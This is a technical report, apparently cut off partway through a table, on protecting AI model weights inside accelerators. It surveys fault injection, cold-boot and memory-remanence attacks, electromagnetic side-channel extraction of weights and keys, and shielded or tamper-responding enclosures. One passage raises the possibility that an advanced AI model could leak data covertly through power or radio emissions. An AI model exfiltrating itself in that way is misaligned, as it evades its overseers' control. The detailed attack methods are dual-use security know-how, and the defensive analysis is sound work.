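A digital circuit has one clock cycle to finish each step before the chip stores the result. If the supply voltage drops for a moment, the transistors switch more slowly and the chip may store an unfinished result. A clock tick that arrives too early has the same effect. Lasers and precise electromagnetic pulses can flip stored bits directly. Most of these errors crash the chip or don't help the attacker, so the attacker keeps trying until one occurs just as the chip checks whether a signature is valid.

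In the best-known case in cloud hardware, *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), Buhren, Jacob and colleagues attacked the secure processor inside AMD's server CPUs, which is the root of trust for AMD's confidential virtual machines. When the server starts, this processor runs code from read-only memory that verifies the next piece of firmware. By manipulating the supply voltage at the right moment, the researchers made the processor accept their own firmware, which gave them full control of it. They then extracted the keys used to authenticate the CPU. With those keys, an attacker can forge attestation reports without access to the victim's server. AMD could not replace the vulnerable code with an update because it was in read-only memory.

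A similar fault in an H100's Foundation Security Processor could let altered firmware run on the GPU. The firewall around HBM would then no longer protect the weights, and the attacker would not need to open anything. Nobody appears to have published such an attack on a data-centre GPU. Wang and Oswald found that fault attacks on GPUs more often used voltage and frequency settings that software can control. They also note that machine-learning programs tolerate random errors well, so a thief has more reason to target the small security processors than the thousands of arithmetic units.

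Chip designers defend against faults in two main ways. Glitch sensors monitor the voltage, the clock and sometimes light, and reset the chip when a reading leaves its normal range. Redundant checks repeat an important decision, so that one error is not enough to change the outcome.

If a glitch defeats a single check once in 1,000 attempts, and the chip takes three seconds to restart after each failed attempt, the attacker succeeds after about 50 minutes on average. If the attacker must defeat two checks, and the chances of defeating each are independent, the average rises to a million attempts, or 35 days. A cloud operator has that much time with the chip, though a technician at a rack does not. Independence is an optimistic assumption if the chip runs the same code twice at a fixed interval, because the attacker can repeat the glitch. Designers therefore often add a random delay or perform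 the second check differently.

### Debug and test ports

Manufacturers build test access into every complex chip because they cannot otherwise find defects deep inside it. One common method links the chip's internal storage cells into a chain, so that a tester can stop the chip and shift its entire state out through one pin, including any keys it was using. An attacker who finds the test port still active can do the same without breaking any cryptography.

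The simplest defence is a fuse that the manufacturer blows after testing to disconnect the port permanently. This also stops the manufacturer from diagnosing chips returned as faulty. Many designs therefore keep the port but open it only for a signed request, and the safer ones erase all secrets first. The signature check is then another target for fault injection.

According to Nvidia's white paper, confidential mode disables the GPU's debugging port. This is weaker than a blown fuse because the port still exists in the hardware, so its security depends on preventing an attacker from changing the mode while secrets are present. HBM stacks have their own test connections, which an accelerator maker must also keep out of attackers' reach.

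Some debug access works through software, without a connector. One widely used Arm processor core lets software read 15 of its internal memories, including its caches, so that engineers can trace memory errors (Mahmod and Hicks, 2025, *SRAM Has No Chill*).

### Reading secrets from the silicon

A chip's transistors are on one face, under many layers of metal wiring. *SALSy* (2023) distinguishes front-side probing, which makes electrical contact with this wiring, from back-side probing, which reaches the circuits through the silicon underneath.

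Smart cards and other high-security chips often have a shield over the front, usually a fine wire mesh. If someone cuts the mesh, the chip can detect the break and erase its keys. However, *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) points out that an attacker can probe from the back instead. Manufacturers usually mount large accelerators face down, with the back of the silicon towards the cooler, so the attacker reaches the unshielded side first.

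An attacker can also read signals through the back of the chip with a laser instead of a needle, because silicon is transparent to near-infrared light and the reflection from a transistor changes slightly with its voltage. In *On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing* (2017), Tajik, Lohrke and colleagues used this method on a commercial FPGA to recover data that the chip had decrypted internally. They estimated that an attacker would need less than ten working days. Laser attacks usually count as semi-invasive, but the researchers called theirs non-invasive because the back of the chip was already exposed and needed no preparation. Their equipment could only resolve details of about 1 micrometre, yet the attack worked on a chip made with a 28-nanometre process. Current accelerators have much more densely packed transistors, which makes it harder to isolate one signal but does not rule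 the method out.

One defence is to derive keys only when the chip needs them and overwrite them immediately after use. Each key then exists only briefly, and an attacker has to make the chip repeat the operation to observe it. A key stored in fuses remains there without power, so a thief can examine it for months. Nvidia's H100 derives its attestation key at start-up but keeps its permanent identity key in fuses. Gu and colleagues report that only the Secure Processor can access the identity key. This protects the key from other parts of the chip, but not from someone examining the fuses with a microscope.

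### How long memory keeps its contents

DRAM, the type of memory in both host modules and HBM, gradually loses the charges that hold its bits, so the memory controller refreshes them many times a second. Data can remain readable after this refreshing stops, although most people once assumed that they vanished immediately. This persistence is an example of data remanence, and a cold-boot attack exploits it by cutting the power and restarting the memory.

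In *Lest We Remember* (2008), Halderman, Schoen and colleagues tested six computers made between 1999 and 2007. They filled the memory with a known pattern, cut the refresh for different lengths of time and counted the errors. At normal temperatures, all the data disappeared in about 2.5 seconds on the machine that lost it fastest and 35 seconds on the one that lost it slowest. The decay was slow at first, then rapid, then slow again. Cooling the memory made the data last far longer.

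The researchers also showed that a thief can recover a key from an imperfect copy of memory. Encryption software usually expands an AES key into a series of numbers, one for each round of the cipher, and keeps them all in memory. These numbers are related in a known way, so they work like an error-correcting code. Even after 10 per cent of the bits had decayed, the researchers could reconstruct nearly any 128-bit key within seconds. Weights have no such redundancy, although a model may still work if a few are damaged.

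Yitbarek, Aga and colleagues tested newer DDR3 and DDR4 modules in *Cold Boot Attacks are Still Hot* (2017). The firmware company 3mdeb later tested DDR4 and DDR5 and found no practical difference between them (*Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests*, 2025).

| Memory | Conditions | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules from 1999–2007 | 25–44 °C | Complete loss after 2.5 to 35 seconds | Halderman and colleagues |
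| Modules from 1999–2006 | About −50 °C | Typically under 1% of bits lost after 10 minutes | Halderman and colleagues |
| One 1999 module | Liquid nitrogen | 0.17% of bits lost after 60 minutes | Halderman and colleagues |
| DDR3 and DDR4 | Normal operating temperature | Much of the data lost within 3 seconds | Yitbarek and colleagues |
| DDR3 and DDR4 | About −25 °C | 90–99% retained after about 5 seconds | Yitbarek and colleagues |
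| DDR4 and DDR5 without error correction | Room temperature | Useful data unlikely after 10 seconds; one module needed 2 minutes | 3mdeb |

Newer memory loses its contents faster because its cells are smaller, but Yitbarek and colleagues argue that this trend is limited because manufacturers cannot shrink the stored charge much further without making memory unreliable or refreshing it more often. The 3mdeb results do not apply directly to servers, which use modules with error correction. On a machine with such modules, the firmware overwrote the memory during start-up, before the testers could measure the decay.

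An attacker can also try to keep memory modules powered while moving them to another computer. In *Warm-Boot Attack on Modern DRAMs*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues did this with laptop DDR4 modules, using an external supply. With the best connections, between 12 and 76 per cent of the data survived, depending on the brand. The paper's headline figure of 94 per cent comes from a test in which the researchers stored data only in positions they knew would survive, which a victim's computer would not do.

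### Scrambling, clearing and temporary keys

Many processors scramble data before writing it to memory. The memory controller combines each block P with a pseudo-random pad S, so the module stores C = P ⊕ S. Engineers introduced scrambling because long runs of identical bits cause electrical noise on the wires. Later versions change the pads at each restart, so a copy of the memory appears unreadable at first.

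This protection is weak because the pads are predictable and the controller reuses them. Bauer, Gruhn and Freiling (2016), in *Lest We Forget*, showed that an attacker needs at most 128 bytes of the original data to unscramble a complete DDR3 image. The Intel processors that Yitbarek and colleagues tested with DDR4 used 4,096 pads of 64 bytes for each memory channel, compared with 16 in the DDR3 versions. On a single 8-gigabyte channel, each pad still covers about 33,000 blocks. Where a program has stored zeros, P is zero, so C is the pad. Memory contains many zeros, and the pads followed a mathematical pattern that made them easy to recognise. Yitbarek's team collected all the pads from less than 16 megabytes of data. Searching an 8-gigabyte image for AES keys took one eight-core machine about 21 hours.

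Strong encryption with a new random key at each start fixes this. The formula can stay the same, but a proper cipher produces a different pad for every block, and knowing one pad does not help an attacker work out the others. The key exists only inside the processor and is lost when the power goes off. Yitbarek and colleagues calculated that a fast cipher could produce the pads while the memory was still fetching the data, so encryption would add no delay.

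The deterministic memory encryption in current server CPUs is also good enough against cold-boot attacks, even though TEE.fail defeated it on the memory bus. TEE.fail relied on observing the same address many times, whereas a cold-boot attacker gets one snapshot. Each confidential virtual machine has its own temporary key, so stolen memory modules contain only ciphertext once that key is gone. This protection works only if the operator has switched memory encryption on.

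Clearing the memory at reset is a more limited defence. If a thief restarts the same machine, its firmware can overwrite all the memory before any other program runs. Computers with error-correcting memory generally do this anyway, because reading cells that hold no valid check bits would cause errors. However, the thief can avoid the overwrite by moving the memory modules to a computer that does not clear them. Clearing the memory at shutdown also fails if the thief cuts the power, because the software has no time to act.

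*CODIC* (2021) proposes building the clearing mechanism into the memory chip. Each time the chip powered on, in any computer, it would destroy its contents row by row before accepting requests. This would stop an ordinary cold-boot attack, but presumably not one that keeps the module powered while it is being moved.

### GPU memory and on-chip memory

On GPUs, "remanence" refers to two different problems. In the first, which needs only software, the GPU stays on and a new program reads data that an earlier one left in memory. Bellekens, Paul and colleagues, in *Data remanence and digital forensic investigation for CUDA Graphics Processing Units*, investigated this risk when several users share a GPU. *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* describes recovering credit card numbers and email contents that programs such as Google Chrome had left in GPU memory. Wang and Oswald write that GPUs have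 historically separated programs less strictly than CPUs have. The remedy is to wipe memory before another program can use it, as the H100 does in confidential mode.

The second problem is how long GPU memory keeps data without power. There appear to be no published measurements for HBM or GDDR. HBM uses the same kind of cell as other DRAM, so its contents probably fade within seconds at room temperature. An accelerator that has just been running a heavy workload is much hotter, which should speed up the decay. These are estimates, so a buyer who needs a reliable number would have to measure it.

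Caches, registers and the working memory of security processors use SRAM, which holds each bit in a small feedback circuit instead of a stored charge. SRAM loses its data almost immediately without power. After the 2008 experiments, several researchers therefore proposed keeping encryption keys only in on-chip memory. Mahmod and Hicks tested that advice by cooling a small Arm computer to −40 °C and interrupting its power for a few milliseconds. About half of the recovered bits were wrong, the same error rate as guessing.

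They then used a different method, which they call Volt Boot. Modern chips often have separate power supplies for their memories and their computing cores, to save energy. The researchers kept the memory supply on while the rest of the chip restarted, and then read the old contents. On three Arm processors they recovered data from caches, registers or other on-chip memory with 100 per cent accuracy. Hardware that always clears its SRAM when it starts would prevent the attack. Lee and colleagues say that such attacks could work on AI accelerators, but that researchers had demonstrated them only on general-purpose processors.

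SRAM can also keep a lasting trace of a value it has stored for a long time, because the cells age differently depending on what they hold. Halderman and colleagues cite earlier advice not to leave a key in the same memory location for more than several minutes. *Defense-in-Depth* warns that traces may outlast deliberate erasure, which matters for enclosures that wipe keys when they detect an intruder.

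### An accelerator pulled from a running rack

If a technician removes an accelerator from a running server and steals it, the HBM cells that held plaintext weights a moment earlier start to lose their charge.

To read the weights, the thief has to power the accelerator up again within seconds. Unlike a removable host memory module, an HBM stack cannot be moved to a computer that skips clearing memory at start-up, because its only memory controller is in the same package. Clearing at start-up is therefore a much stronger defence for HBM than for host memory. It works only if the accelerator overwrites all of its memory before it accepts commands, so a buyer should ask the manufacturer to confirm this.

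Cooling would give the thief more time, but probably not enough to open the package. Opening it can take hours and often involves heat, acid or grinding, and the thief would have to keep the memory cold throughout. A thief might instead restart the accelerator and use a well-timed fault to skip the step that clears the memory. This is possible in principle, but the thief would have to carry out a difficult attack in the few seconds before the data fade, and nobody appears to have demonstrated it.

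The session keys are also lost when the power is cut. A thief who also recorded the PCIe traffic cannot decrypt it later, even with the accelerator's permanent identity key, because that key only signs messages. The secret that protected the traffic came from temporary numbers on both sides.

The weights in a stolen accelerator are probably safe within a minute, but its identity key remains in fuses, and the thief can spend months trying to extract it. With the key, the thief could impersonate the GPU and persuade a customer to send weights to an unprotected machine. The operator can prevent this by reporting the loss, so that the manufacturer revokes the GPU's certificate and verifiers reject it.

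Unless the server encrypts its host memory, a well-informed thief would probably take the host memory modules instead, because they are easier to remove and read.

### Scattering weights across GPU memory

Serving software normally stores a model in an orderly layout. CloakLM, the software that Jain and colleagues propose for plaintext HBM, breaks up this layout by moving the model's 2-megabyte pages to random locations. In their test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this reduced the share of the model's address ranges that were adjacent in physical memory from more than 91 per cent to 2.4 per cent.

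The researchers copied the GPU's memory and tried to reassemble the model by testing possible orders of the pieces. They reconstructed up to 11 gigabytes in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not reconstruct even 64 megabytes in the same time with it. Sixty-four megabytes fill 32 pages, which can be arranged in 32! (about 2.6 × 10³⁵) orders, so trying them all would be about as hard as guessing a 118-bit key.

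Shuffling takes about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and the researchers measured no slowdown in normal operation. CloakLM also fills the PCIe link with meaningless traffic, which increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes out of the GPU from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. The extra traffic adds about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte to the time it takes to load a model.

The comparison with a 118-bit key overstates the protection, however, because a clever attacker would not try the page orders blindly. Each page still contains about a million two-byte weights in their original sequence. Pages from the same layer may have similar statistics, which would help the attacker group them. If the model is a modified version of a public one, the attacker could find each page's place directly by comparing it with the public weights.

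The page tables, which a GPU uses to find scattered pages, are also a weak point. The Rowhammer attack by Lin and colleagues relied on these tables being in GPU memory, so an attacker who could read all of HBM would probably get them along with the weights. Jain and colleagues exclude attackers who can read these mappings, and say they aim to make reconstruction cost more than training a new model. CloakLM is most useful against someone who captures only part of the memory, or who records the loading traffic on a server without confidential computing. It offers much less protection against a laboratory that can read an entire HBM stack.

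## Leakage through power use and electromagnetic emissions

An attacker can measure the current an accelerator chip draws and the radio waves it emits without opening its package, and both change with the data the chip is processing. Encrypting memory and links does not stop this side channel, because the chip computes on plaintext.

Eavesdroppers have exploited electromagnetic emissions since the Second World War, according to *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024). Wim van Eck published the first study of the risk that used equipment anyone could buy. In the 1990s, Paul Kocher and others used similar physical measurements to attack smart cards, and most attacks on AI chips adapt their methods.

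### Why switching transistors reveal data

A chip represents each bit as a high or low voltage on a wire. Changing a bit from 0 to 1 draws charge from the power supply, and changing it back releases that charge to ground. A bit that keeps its value uses far less energy, so the current in any clock cycle depends on how many bits change. Suppose a register, a small store for one number, holds 0110. Overwriting it with 1001 changes all four bits and draws more current than overwriting it with 0101, which changes only two.

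Engineers call the number of changed bits the Hamming distance. Varying currents also produce electromagnetic waves, and *A Survey of Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks* (2019) notes that manufacturers can reduce these emissions but cannot eliminate them. A small coil near the chip picks them up without electrical contact. It can also pick up one part of the chip more strongly than the rest, whereas the power supply carries the combined current of every part.

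### Testing guesses against measurements

A single recording of the signal, called a trace, often shows where one layer of a network ends and the next begins. The effect of one number is usually much weaker than the noise from the rest of the chip, so attackers look for it across many traces, usually with correlation analysis.

A neural network multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the products. After j products, the running total is

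s_j = s_{j−1} + w_j · x_j

where x_j is an input the attacker knows and w_j is the weight they want. The attack works like this:

1. The attacker runs the network many times with different known inputs and records a trace each time.
2. For each possible value of w_j, the attacker calculates how many bits would change in each run when s_j replaces s_{j−1}.
3. The attacker compares these predictions with the measured signal across all the runs.
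4. The value whose predictions fit best is probably the weight. The attacker now knows s_j and can move on to the next weight.

The measure of fit is the correlation coefficient:

ρ = cov(H, T) / (σ_H · σ_T)

H is the predicted number of changed bits, T is the measured signal, cov is their covariance and σ is the standard deviation of each. The number of traces the attacker needs is roughly proportional to 1/ρ². If the right guess gives a correlation ρ of 0.1, a few thousand traces are enough, but a correlation of 0.001 requires tens of millions.

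The same method works on encryption keys. Early in an AES calculation, the chip combines each byte of the key with one byte of data, so the attacker can test the 256 possible values of each byte separately. A 32-byte key therefore takes 32 × 256 = 8,192 guesses instead of 2²⁵⁶.

### Architecture, weights and keys

Reports of "model theft" through emissions can refer to very different secrets. One is the architecture, which is the list of layers with their types and sizes. It fills no more than a few kilobytes, and an attacker can often infer it from the overall shape of a power or electromagnetic trace. Stealing it saves a competitor some design work at most.

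The exact weights are much harder to get, because the attacker has to tell one number from another billions of times. Timing reveals little more than how long each layer takes because, as Lee and colleagues point out, an accelerator's arithmetic circuits take a fixed number of clock cycles whatever the data.

Cryptographic keys are the traditional target of these methods, and a thief who already has the encrypted weights needs nothing else.

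### Experiments with probes and antennas

*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski et al., 2023) was the first work to recover a network's weights from a GPU through a physical side channel. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey et al., 2025) recovered architectures from Google's Edge TPU, a chip for small devices that uses about 2 watts. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov et al., 2026) attacked the specialised matrix circuits that modern GPUs use for AI, and included attempts to measure from a distance. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar et al., 2026) targeted a language model's output instead of its weights.

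| Attack | Device | Position of probe | Traces | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BarraCUDA | Nvidia Jetson Nano | Beside the chip, heat sink removed | Up to 20 million | 9,564 weights and biases |
| BarraCUDA | Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano | Beside the chip, heat sink removed | Up to 3 million | 316 weights |
| TPUXtract | Google Edge TPU | On the chip, fan and heat sink removed | Target compared with trial models, layer by layer | Layer settings, with 99.91% accuracy |
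| Kraken, close | Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano | On or near the exposed chip | About 100,000 on average | All 288 weights of one layer |
| Kraken, distant | Nvidia GeForce RTX 4090 | 100 cm away, through glass | 2 million | One weight exactly; two others narrowed down |
| Alhalawani and colleagues | Raspberry Pi 5 | Under the circuit board | 120,750, including those for training | Which of 50 words the model produced, with 97.2% accuracy |

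In the BarraCUDA experiments, Horvath and colleagues needed ten days to record the traces from the Jetson Nano and about six minutes of computing for each weight. They attacked a version of EfficientNet, an image classifier with millions of parameters, and recovered parameters only from its first layers. They think they could not extract the whole model themselves, but that a well-funded company or state could. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access.

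TPUXtract recovers a model's architecture but not its weights, although its 99.91 per cent figure sometimes leads readers to think otherwise. The attacker works out the first layer, then builds trial models that start with that layer and differ in the next one. The attacker runs these on the same hardware and keeps the one whose emissions best match the target's. Because each step identifies only one layer, the method also works on architectures that nobody has measured before. The attacker must be able to load their own models onto the device. NC State, the researchers' university, says they disclosed the weakness to Google.

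Kraken improved on BarraCUDA by predicting power use more accurately. A GPU runs threads in groups of 32, and many of these threads multiply the same weight by different inputs at once. Horvath and colleagues added up the predicted effects of all these multiplications instead of modelling one thread. For one weight, combining three such sums cut the required number of traces to about 10,000.

Recovering a user's data can take far fewer measurements than recovering weights. Alhalawani's team used most of its traces to train a recognition program, which could then identify a word from a single trace. When the model produced a word outside the training set, the program ranked it among its top 100 candidates, out of about 128,000, in 67 per cent of cases. However, the researchers fixed the processor's speed and always had the model produce the word at the same point in its reply, and neither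 condition holds on a busy server.

### From a small module to a kilowatt accelerator

Attackers can probably recover a neural network's architecture from large chips. Reviewing earlier research, Kurian and colleagues list attacks that did this on Nvidia's K40, an old server card, and on the Titan V, a desktop card with the same chip as a later server accelerator. *Energon* (2025) reports that GPUs running transformers, the type of network behind language models, leak information through power use and heat.

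No published experiment appears to have recovered weights from a current data-centre accelerator. The closest published target is the RTX 4090, which has 128 multiprocessors (blocks of computing cores) compared with 132 in an H100. But the Kraken result on this card is very limited. The experiment assumed that seven weights in a group of eight were already known and searched 5,106 possible values for the eighth. In three different parts of a small Llama model, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth. Kraken describes its attack from a distance as a proof of concept that isn't yet practical.

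The attack is harder on a large chip. A Jetson Nano has one multiprocessor, while an H100 has 132. If all 132 produced equal and independent noise, and the probe picked up each one equally well, the attacker would need about 132 times as many traces, or 2.6 billion instead of 20 million. A probe close to one multiprocessor would need fewer traces, but the cooler is in the way, and the H100 cannot run for long without it. The attacker might instead measure at the power components around the package, since BarraCUDA worked best at such a spot on the Orin Nano.

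Language models' weights are also harder to recover than those of the image classifiers in these tests. A matrix circuit adds several products before it stores a result, and on the RTX 4090 that result depends on eight 16-bit weights, so guessing all eight together would mean 2¹²⁸ combinations. An attacker who could vary one input and hold the other seven constant would face at most 2⁴⁴ combinations. However, a language model converts each piece of text into a fixed list of numbers, so the attacker cannot choose the inputs freely. If the model is secret, the attacker doesn't know those numbers either.

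Processing many requests at once provides only limited protection. When BarraCUDA increased the batch size from 1 image to 16, the number of traces needed rose only from about 300,000 to 500,000. Those images were all known, however, whereas other customers' prompts are unknown and act as noise. A cloud operator can remove that noise by sending the other customers to different machines and submitting its own prompts to the one it is measuring.

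The number of weights is the largest obstacle. BarraCUDA's analysis takes five minutes for each 8-bit weight, so 70 billion weights would take one graphics card about 666,000 years. A million cards could finish in eight months, but an attacker with that many could train their own model. Although the methods are improving quickly, even a thousandfold gain in speed would leave about 666 years of work for one card.

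Keys are a more plausible target on a large accelerator. Loading a 70-gigabyte model over encrypted PCIe takes about 4.4 billion AES operations, all under one key or a few, and each operation gives an attacker another chance to measure. Nobody appears to have published such an attack on a data-centre GPU, and Nvidia does not say how well its encryption circuits resist one. *Leaking at the Edge*, by Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, describes attacks that need physical access as not feasible in data centres. That is reasonable for outsiders, but the company that runs the building already has physical access.

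### How long a leak takes

If a side channel yields correct bits at a steady rate, the time to copy a secret is

time = 8 × bytes ÷ bits per second

A 70-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up 560 billion bits. Copying it at 5 kilobits per second would take about 3.5 years. That rate is assumed for illustration and is far faster than any in the experiments above.

| Secret | Size | Time at 5 kilobits per second |
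|---|---|---|
| 70-billion-parameter model, 8 bits per parameter | 70 gigabytes | 3.5 years |
| The same model, 4 bits per parameter | 35 gigabytes | 1.8 years |
| Adapter with 200 million parameters, 8 bits each | 200 megabytes | 3.7 days |
| Encryption key | 32 bytes | 0.05 seconds |

The adapter in the third row is a small set of extra weights that a company trains to customise a public model. A thief can download the public model, and so needs to steal only the adapter. In the Kraken paper, Horvath and colleagues consider such adapters the most practical target for stealing weights.

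A model that takes 3.5 years to copy will probably be obsolete by the time the copy is finished. But an operator with 1,000 servers running the same model could measure a different part of it on each, which would cut the time to 1.3 days.

The formula also fits correlation attacks poorly, because they do not extract data at a steady rate. One set of traces can reveal many weights, as long as it covers the moments when the chip uses them. BarraCUDA predicts that attacking more layers of the Jetson Nano's network would not require more traces. The main difficulty then becomes storing and analysing the traces. Twenty million traces of one small layer, at 400,000 samples each, already contain 8 trillion samples.

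The formula works well for deliberate transmission. Malicious software on an isolated server could switch heavy computation on and off to send a message through the power line or by radio, and Thiergart and colleagues raise the possibility that an advanced AI model could do so itself. Limits on outgoing network traffic would not affect such transmissions.

### Defences inside the chip

Masking splits a secret into random parts. To multiply a secret weight w by an input x, the chip picks a new random number r each time and calculates

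w · x = (w − r) · x + r · x

The attacker cannot predict either product from a guess about w, because r is different in every run. They have to combine the leakage from both products, which also combines the noise. Each additional random part multiplies the number of traces needed, by a large factor on a noisy chip.

Masking at least doubles the number of multiplications, and other operations need more computation. It also works best with whole numbers that wrap around at a maximum, like the hours on a clock, because r can then hide w completely. AI chips often use floating-point numbers, which do not wrap around. Masking therefore suits a small encryption circuit much better than the thousands of arithmetic units in an accelerator. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) looks at adding side-channel protection to Edge TPUs, which are far smaller than data centre accelerators.

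Designers can also add noise, for example by running meaningless calculations alongside the real ones. This only delays an attacker, who can remove the noise by averaging many traces. Making an attack take 100 times as many traces requires 100 times as much noise power, which is unattractive on a chip that already draws a kilowatt. Shuffling the order of the multiplications takes less power and prevents the attacker from knowing which moment in the trace belongs to which weight.

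The BarraCUDA paper suggests another possible low-overhead defence. Many layers add a secret constant, the bias, at the end of each sum. If the chip starts the sum with the bias instead, the attacker has to guess the bias and the first weight together. With 16-bit numbers, this raises the number of candidates from about 65,000 to about 4.3 billion.

Constant-power designs are meant to remove the signal altogether. In one common type, every bit travels on a pair of wires that carry opposite values, so one of the two switches in each cycle regardless of the data. This takes roughly twice the circuitry and power, and small differences between the wires still leak a little information. Like masking, this approach makes sense mainly for the part of the chip that handles keys.

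A system can also protect a key by replacing it before an attacker has collected enough traces to recover it. Weights lack this defence because they stay the same for as long as the model is in service.

### Power filters and shielded racks

A filter on the power line smooths out fast changes in current, so someone measuring further along the line sees less detail. Slow changes are harder to hide because the filter has to store more energy. Covering a swing of 1 kilowatt for one second takes 1,000 joules. An observer may therefore still see when a job starts or stops, though not the values it processes. Filtering the building's supply does not protect against a probe beside the chip.

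Shielding puts the equipment in a closed metal box that reflects and absorbs radio waves. Governments call the protection of equipment against revealing emissions TEMPEST, and Thiergart and colleagues require it for the rooms that contain the most valuable models. Their SL5 draft adds shielded racks that reduce emissions by 100 decibels (dB) from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. Decibels convert to a power ratio like this:

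power outside ÷ power inside = 10^(−dB/10)

Attenuation of 100 dB lets out one ten-billionth (10⁻¹⁰) of the power. If a server emitted 1 watt of radio power, 0.1 nanowatts would escape the rack.

A shield weakens the chip's noise as much as its signal, so the attacker needs more traces only once both fall below the noise of the attacker's own receiver. Beyond that point, every further 10 dB of attenuation multiplies the number of traces needed by ten.

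Thiergart and colleagues attribute the draft's figure of 100 dB from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz to NSA's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994), but that document applies it to the filters on power lines and sets the requirement for the enclosure in a separate graph. Low-frequency magnetic fields pass through metal most easily, and NAVFAC's *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures, Welded Type* (2011), a US military guide, sets a default of only 60 dB against them at 14 kilohertz, rising to 100 dB at 200 kilohertz. Requiring 100 dB at 1 kilohertz would be much stricter. Thiergart and colleagues list the right level for racks as an open question.

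Commercial shielded racks vary in how well they block emissions. ETS-Lindgren's *Model 5260 Shielded Rack Enclosure (SRE)* offers up to 100 dB of shielding at 10 gigahertz. Another of the company's racks offers up to 80 dB over much of its frequency range but 60 dB at 10 gigahertz, according to its datasheet (ETS-Lindgren, 2026), which lets 10,000 times as much power escape as 100 dB would. Putting the weaker rack in a secure room does not necessarily make up the difference. According to In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, the construction methods that US agencies recommend for secure rooms fall short of the NSA's specification, which requires a shield on all six sides with special doors and filters.

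### Openings for air, liquid and cables

Servers in a sealed metal box would overheat, so air has to enter through a honeycomb of narrow metal tubes. Radio waves fade quickly in a tube much narrower than their wavelength, losing about 30 dB for every tube diameter they travel. A tube 5 millimetres wide and 20 millimetres long therefore weakens a 10-gigahertz signal by about 120 dB, which leaves some margin for the combined leakage through the thousands of tubes in a vent.

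The honeycomb also slows the air. A rack of 72 accelerators draws roughly 120 kilowatts. If the air warms by 15 °C on its way through, cooling the rack takes about 6.7 cubic metres of air per second. At 3 metres per second, the speed at which NAVFAC specifies the vents' resistance, the intake would need 2.2 square metres of honeycomb, nearly twice the area of the rack's front. Operators already cool such racks mainly with liquid, which needs much smaller openings. But a pipe wider than about 13 millimetres may need a metal insert to reach 100 dB at 10 gigahertz, and water in a pipe lets lower frequencies through than air would.

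A copper cable can leak more than a hole of the same size, because it can pick up signals inside the box and radiate them outside like an antenna. Every power line therefore needs a filter. Fast data links cannot pass through such a filter, so they have to leave the rack as optical fibre, which conducts no electricity. NAVFAC's guide accepts fibre without filtering. It also requires a non-metallic section in metal conduits just outside a TEMPEST shield, so that the conduit doesn't carry signals out.

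One poor joint can weaken the shielding of the whole rack. If the walls block 100 dB but a worn door seal blocks only 60 dB, the rack blocks little more than 60 dB. The NSA's specification therefore calls for tests around doors, air ducts and filters, and the lowest result counts as the rating for the whole enclosure. The seals also wear with use. NAVFAC asks for latches and hinges that last 10,000 openings without loss of shielding, which is sensible where technicians replace parts every day.

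A shielded rack does not contain emissions while its door is open, and anyone with permission to open it can leave a probe and a recorder inside. The rack is therefore useful against a receiver in the next room or a neighbouring customer's cage, but gives little protection from the operator.

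## Enclosures that detect intrusion and erase secrets

For decades, banks and other organisations have protected their most important cryptographic keys with sealed devices that detect intrusion and erase the keys before anyone can read them. These devices are often no larger than an expansion card. A rack of accelerators gives off far more heat and needs regular repairs, so engineers cannot simply enlarge the same design.

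### Resistance, evidence and response

Tamper resistance makes an intrusion hard, tamper evidence leaves visible signs of one, and tamper response detects one and acts immediately. Sellers often call a product "tamper-proof" without saying which of these it has, and it may have only one.

A steel cage with a good lock provides resistance, but if a burglar picks the lock and closes it again, there is no sign of the visit and the servers inside keep running as before. A paper seal across a server's lid provides evidence. It doesn't make the lid harder to open or trigger any reaction, but an inspector can later see the tear. A switch under an ordinary lid provides response if it erases the server's keys when the lid comes off, even though an intruder can remove the lid in seconds and replace it without leaving a mark.

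A tripped lid switch also leaves some evidence of intrusion, because the server stops working without its keys. However, a flat battery has the same effect, so an operator who blames the battery and reloads the keys may be giving them to a machine that now contains a probe. Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that each accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal, and that the operator investigate any accelerator whose signal stops.

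Erasing secrets on intrusion matters most against an attacker with plenty of time. In *Can't Touch This*, Götte and Scheuermann (2022) cite a 1973 lecture in which David Boak of the NSA said that even the best safes withstand an expert's brute-force attack for only several minutes, and they add that steel has not become much harder since.

### How a hardware security module protects its keys

A hardware security module (HSM) is a small protected computer that stores keys and uses them on request, for example to sign a payment, without revealing them. A typical high-security model has four main protections:

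1. **Mesh.** A fragile foil with fine conductive tracks surrounds the electronics. A circuit inside constantly measures the tracks, and raises an alarm if it finds a break, a short circuit or a change in resistance.
2. **Sensors.** These monitor temperature, supply voltage and sometimes light or radiation. Temperature matters because cold memory keeps its contents for longer without power.
3. **Battery-backed key storage.** The main key is in memory that needs constant power. A battery supplies this memory and the alarm circuit when the module is unplugged.
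4. **Zeroization.** After an alarm, the circuit immediately erases the main key. This key encrypts the module's other secrets, so a few dozen bytes are all that the circuit has to erase.

The monitoring must never stop, or an attacker could switch it off, open the module and switch it on again. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) therefore says that such a system must treat any loss of power as an intrusion. A dead battery then destroys the keys, so owners need a backup of the keys in another module.

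The mesh may miss a needle thin enough to pass between its tracks. Staat and colleagues mention earlier research in which needles defeated the protection of two card-payment terminals. They knew of no successful real-world attack on a state-of-the-art HSM, but they note that manufacturers keep their designs secret, which makes independent testing difficult. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but they find the cost per device hard to estimate.

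### The four physical levels of FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is the US standard for devices that perform cryptography. It sets four levels of physical security, each adding requirements to the one below.

| Level | Main physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components with ordinary protective coatings |
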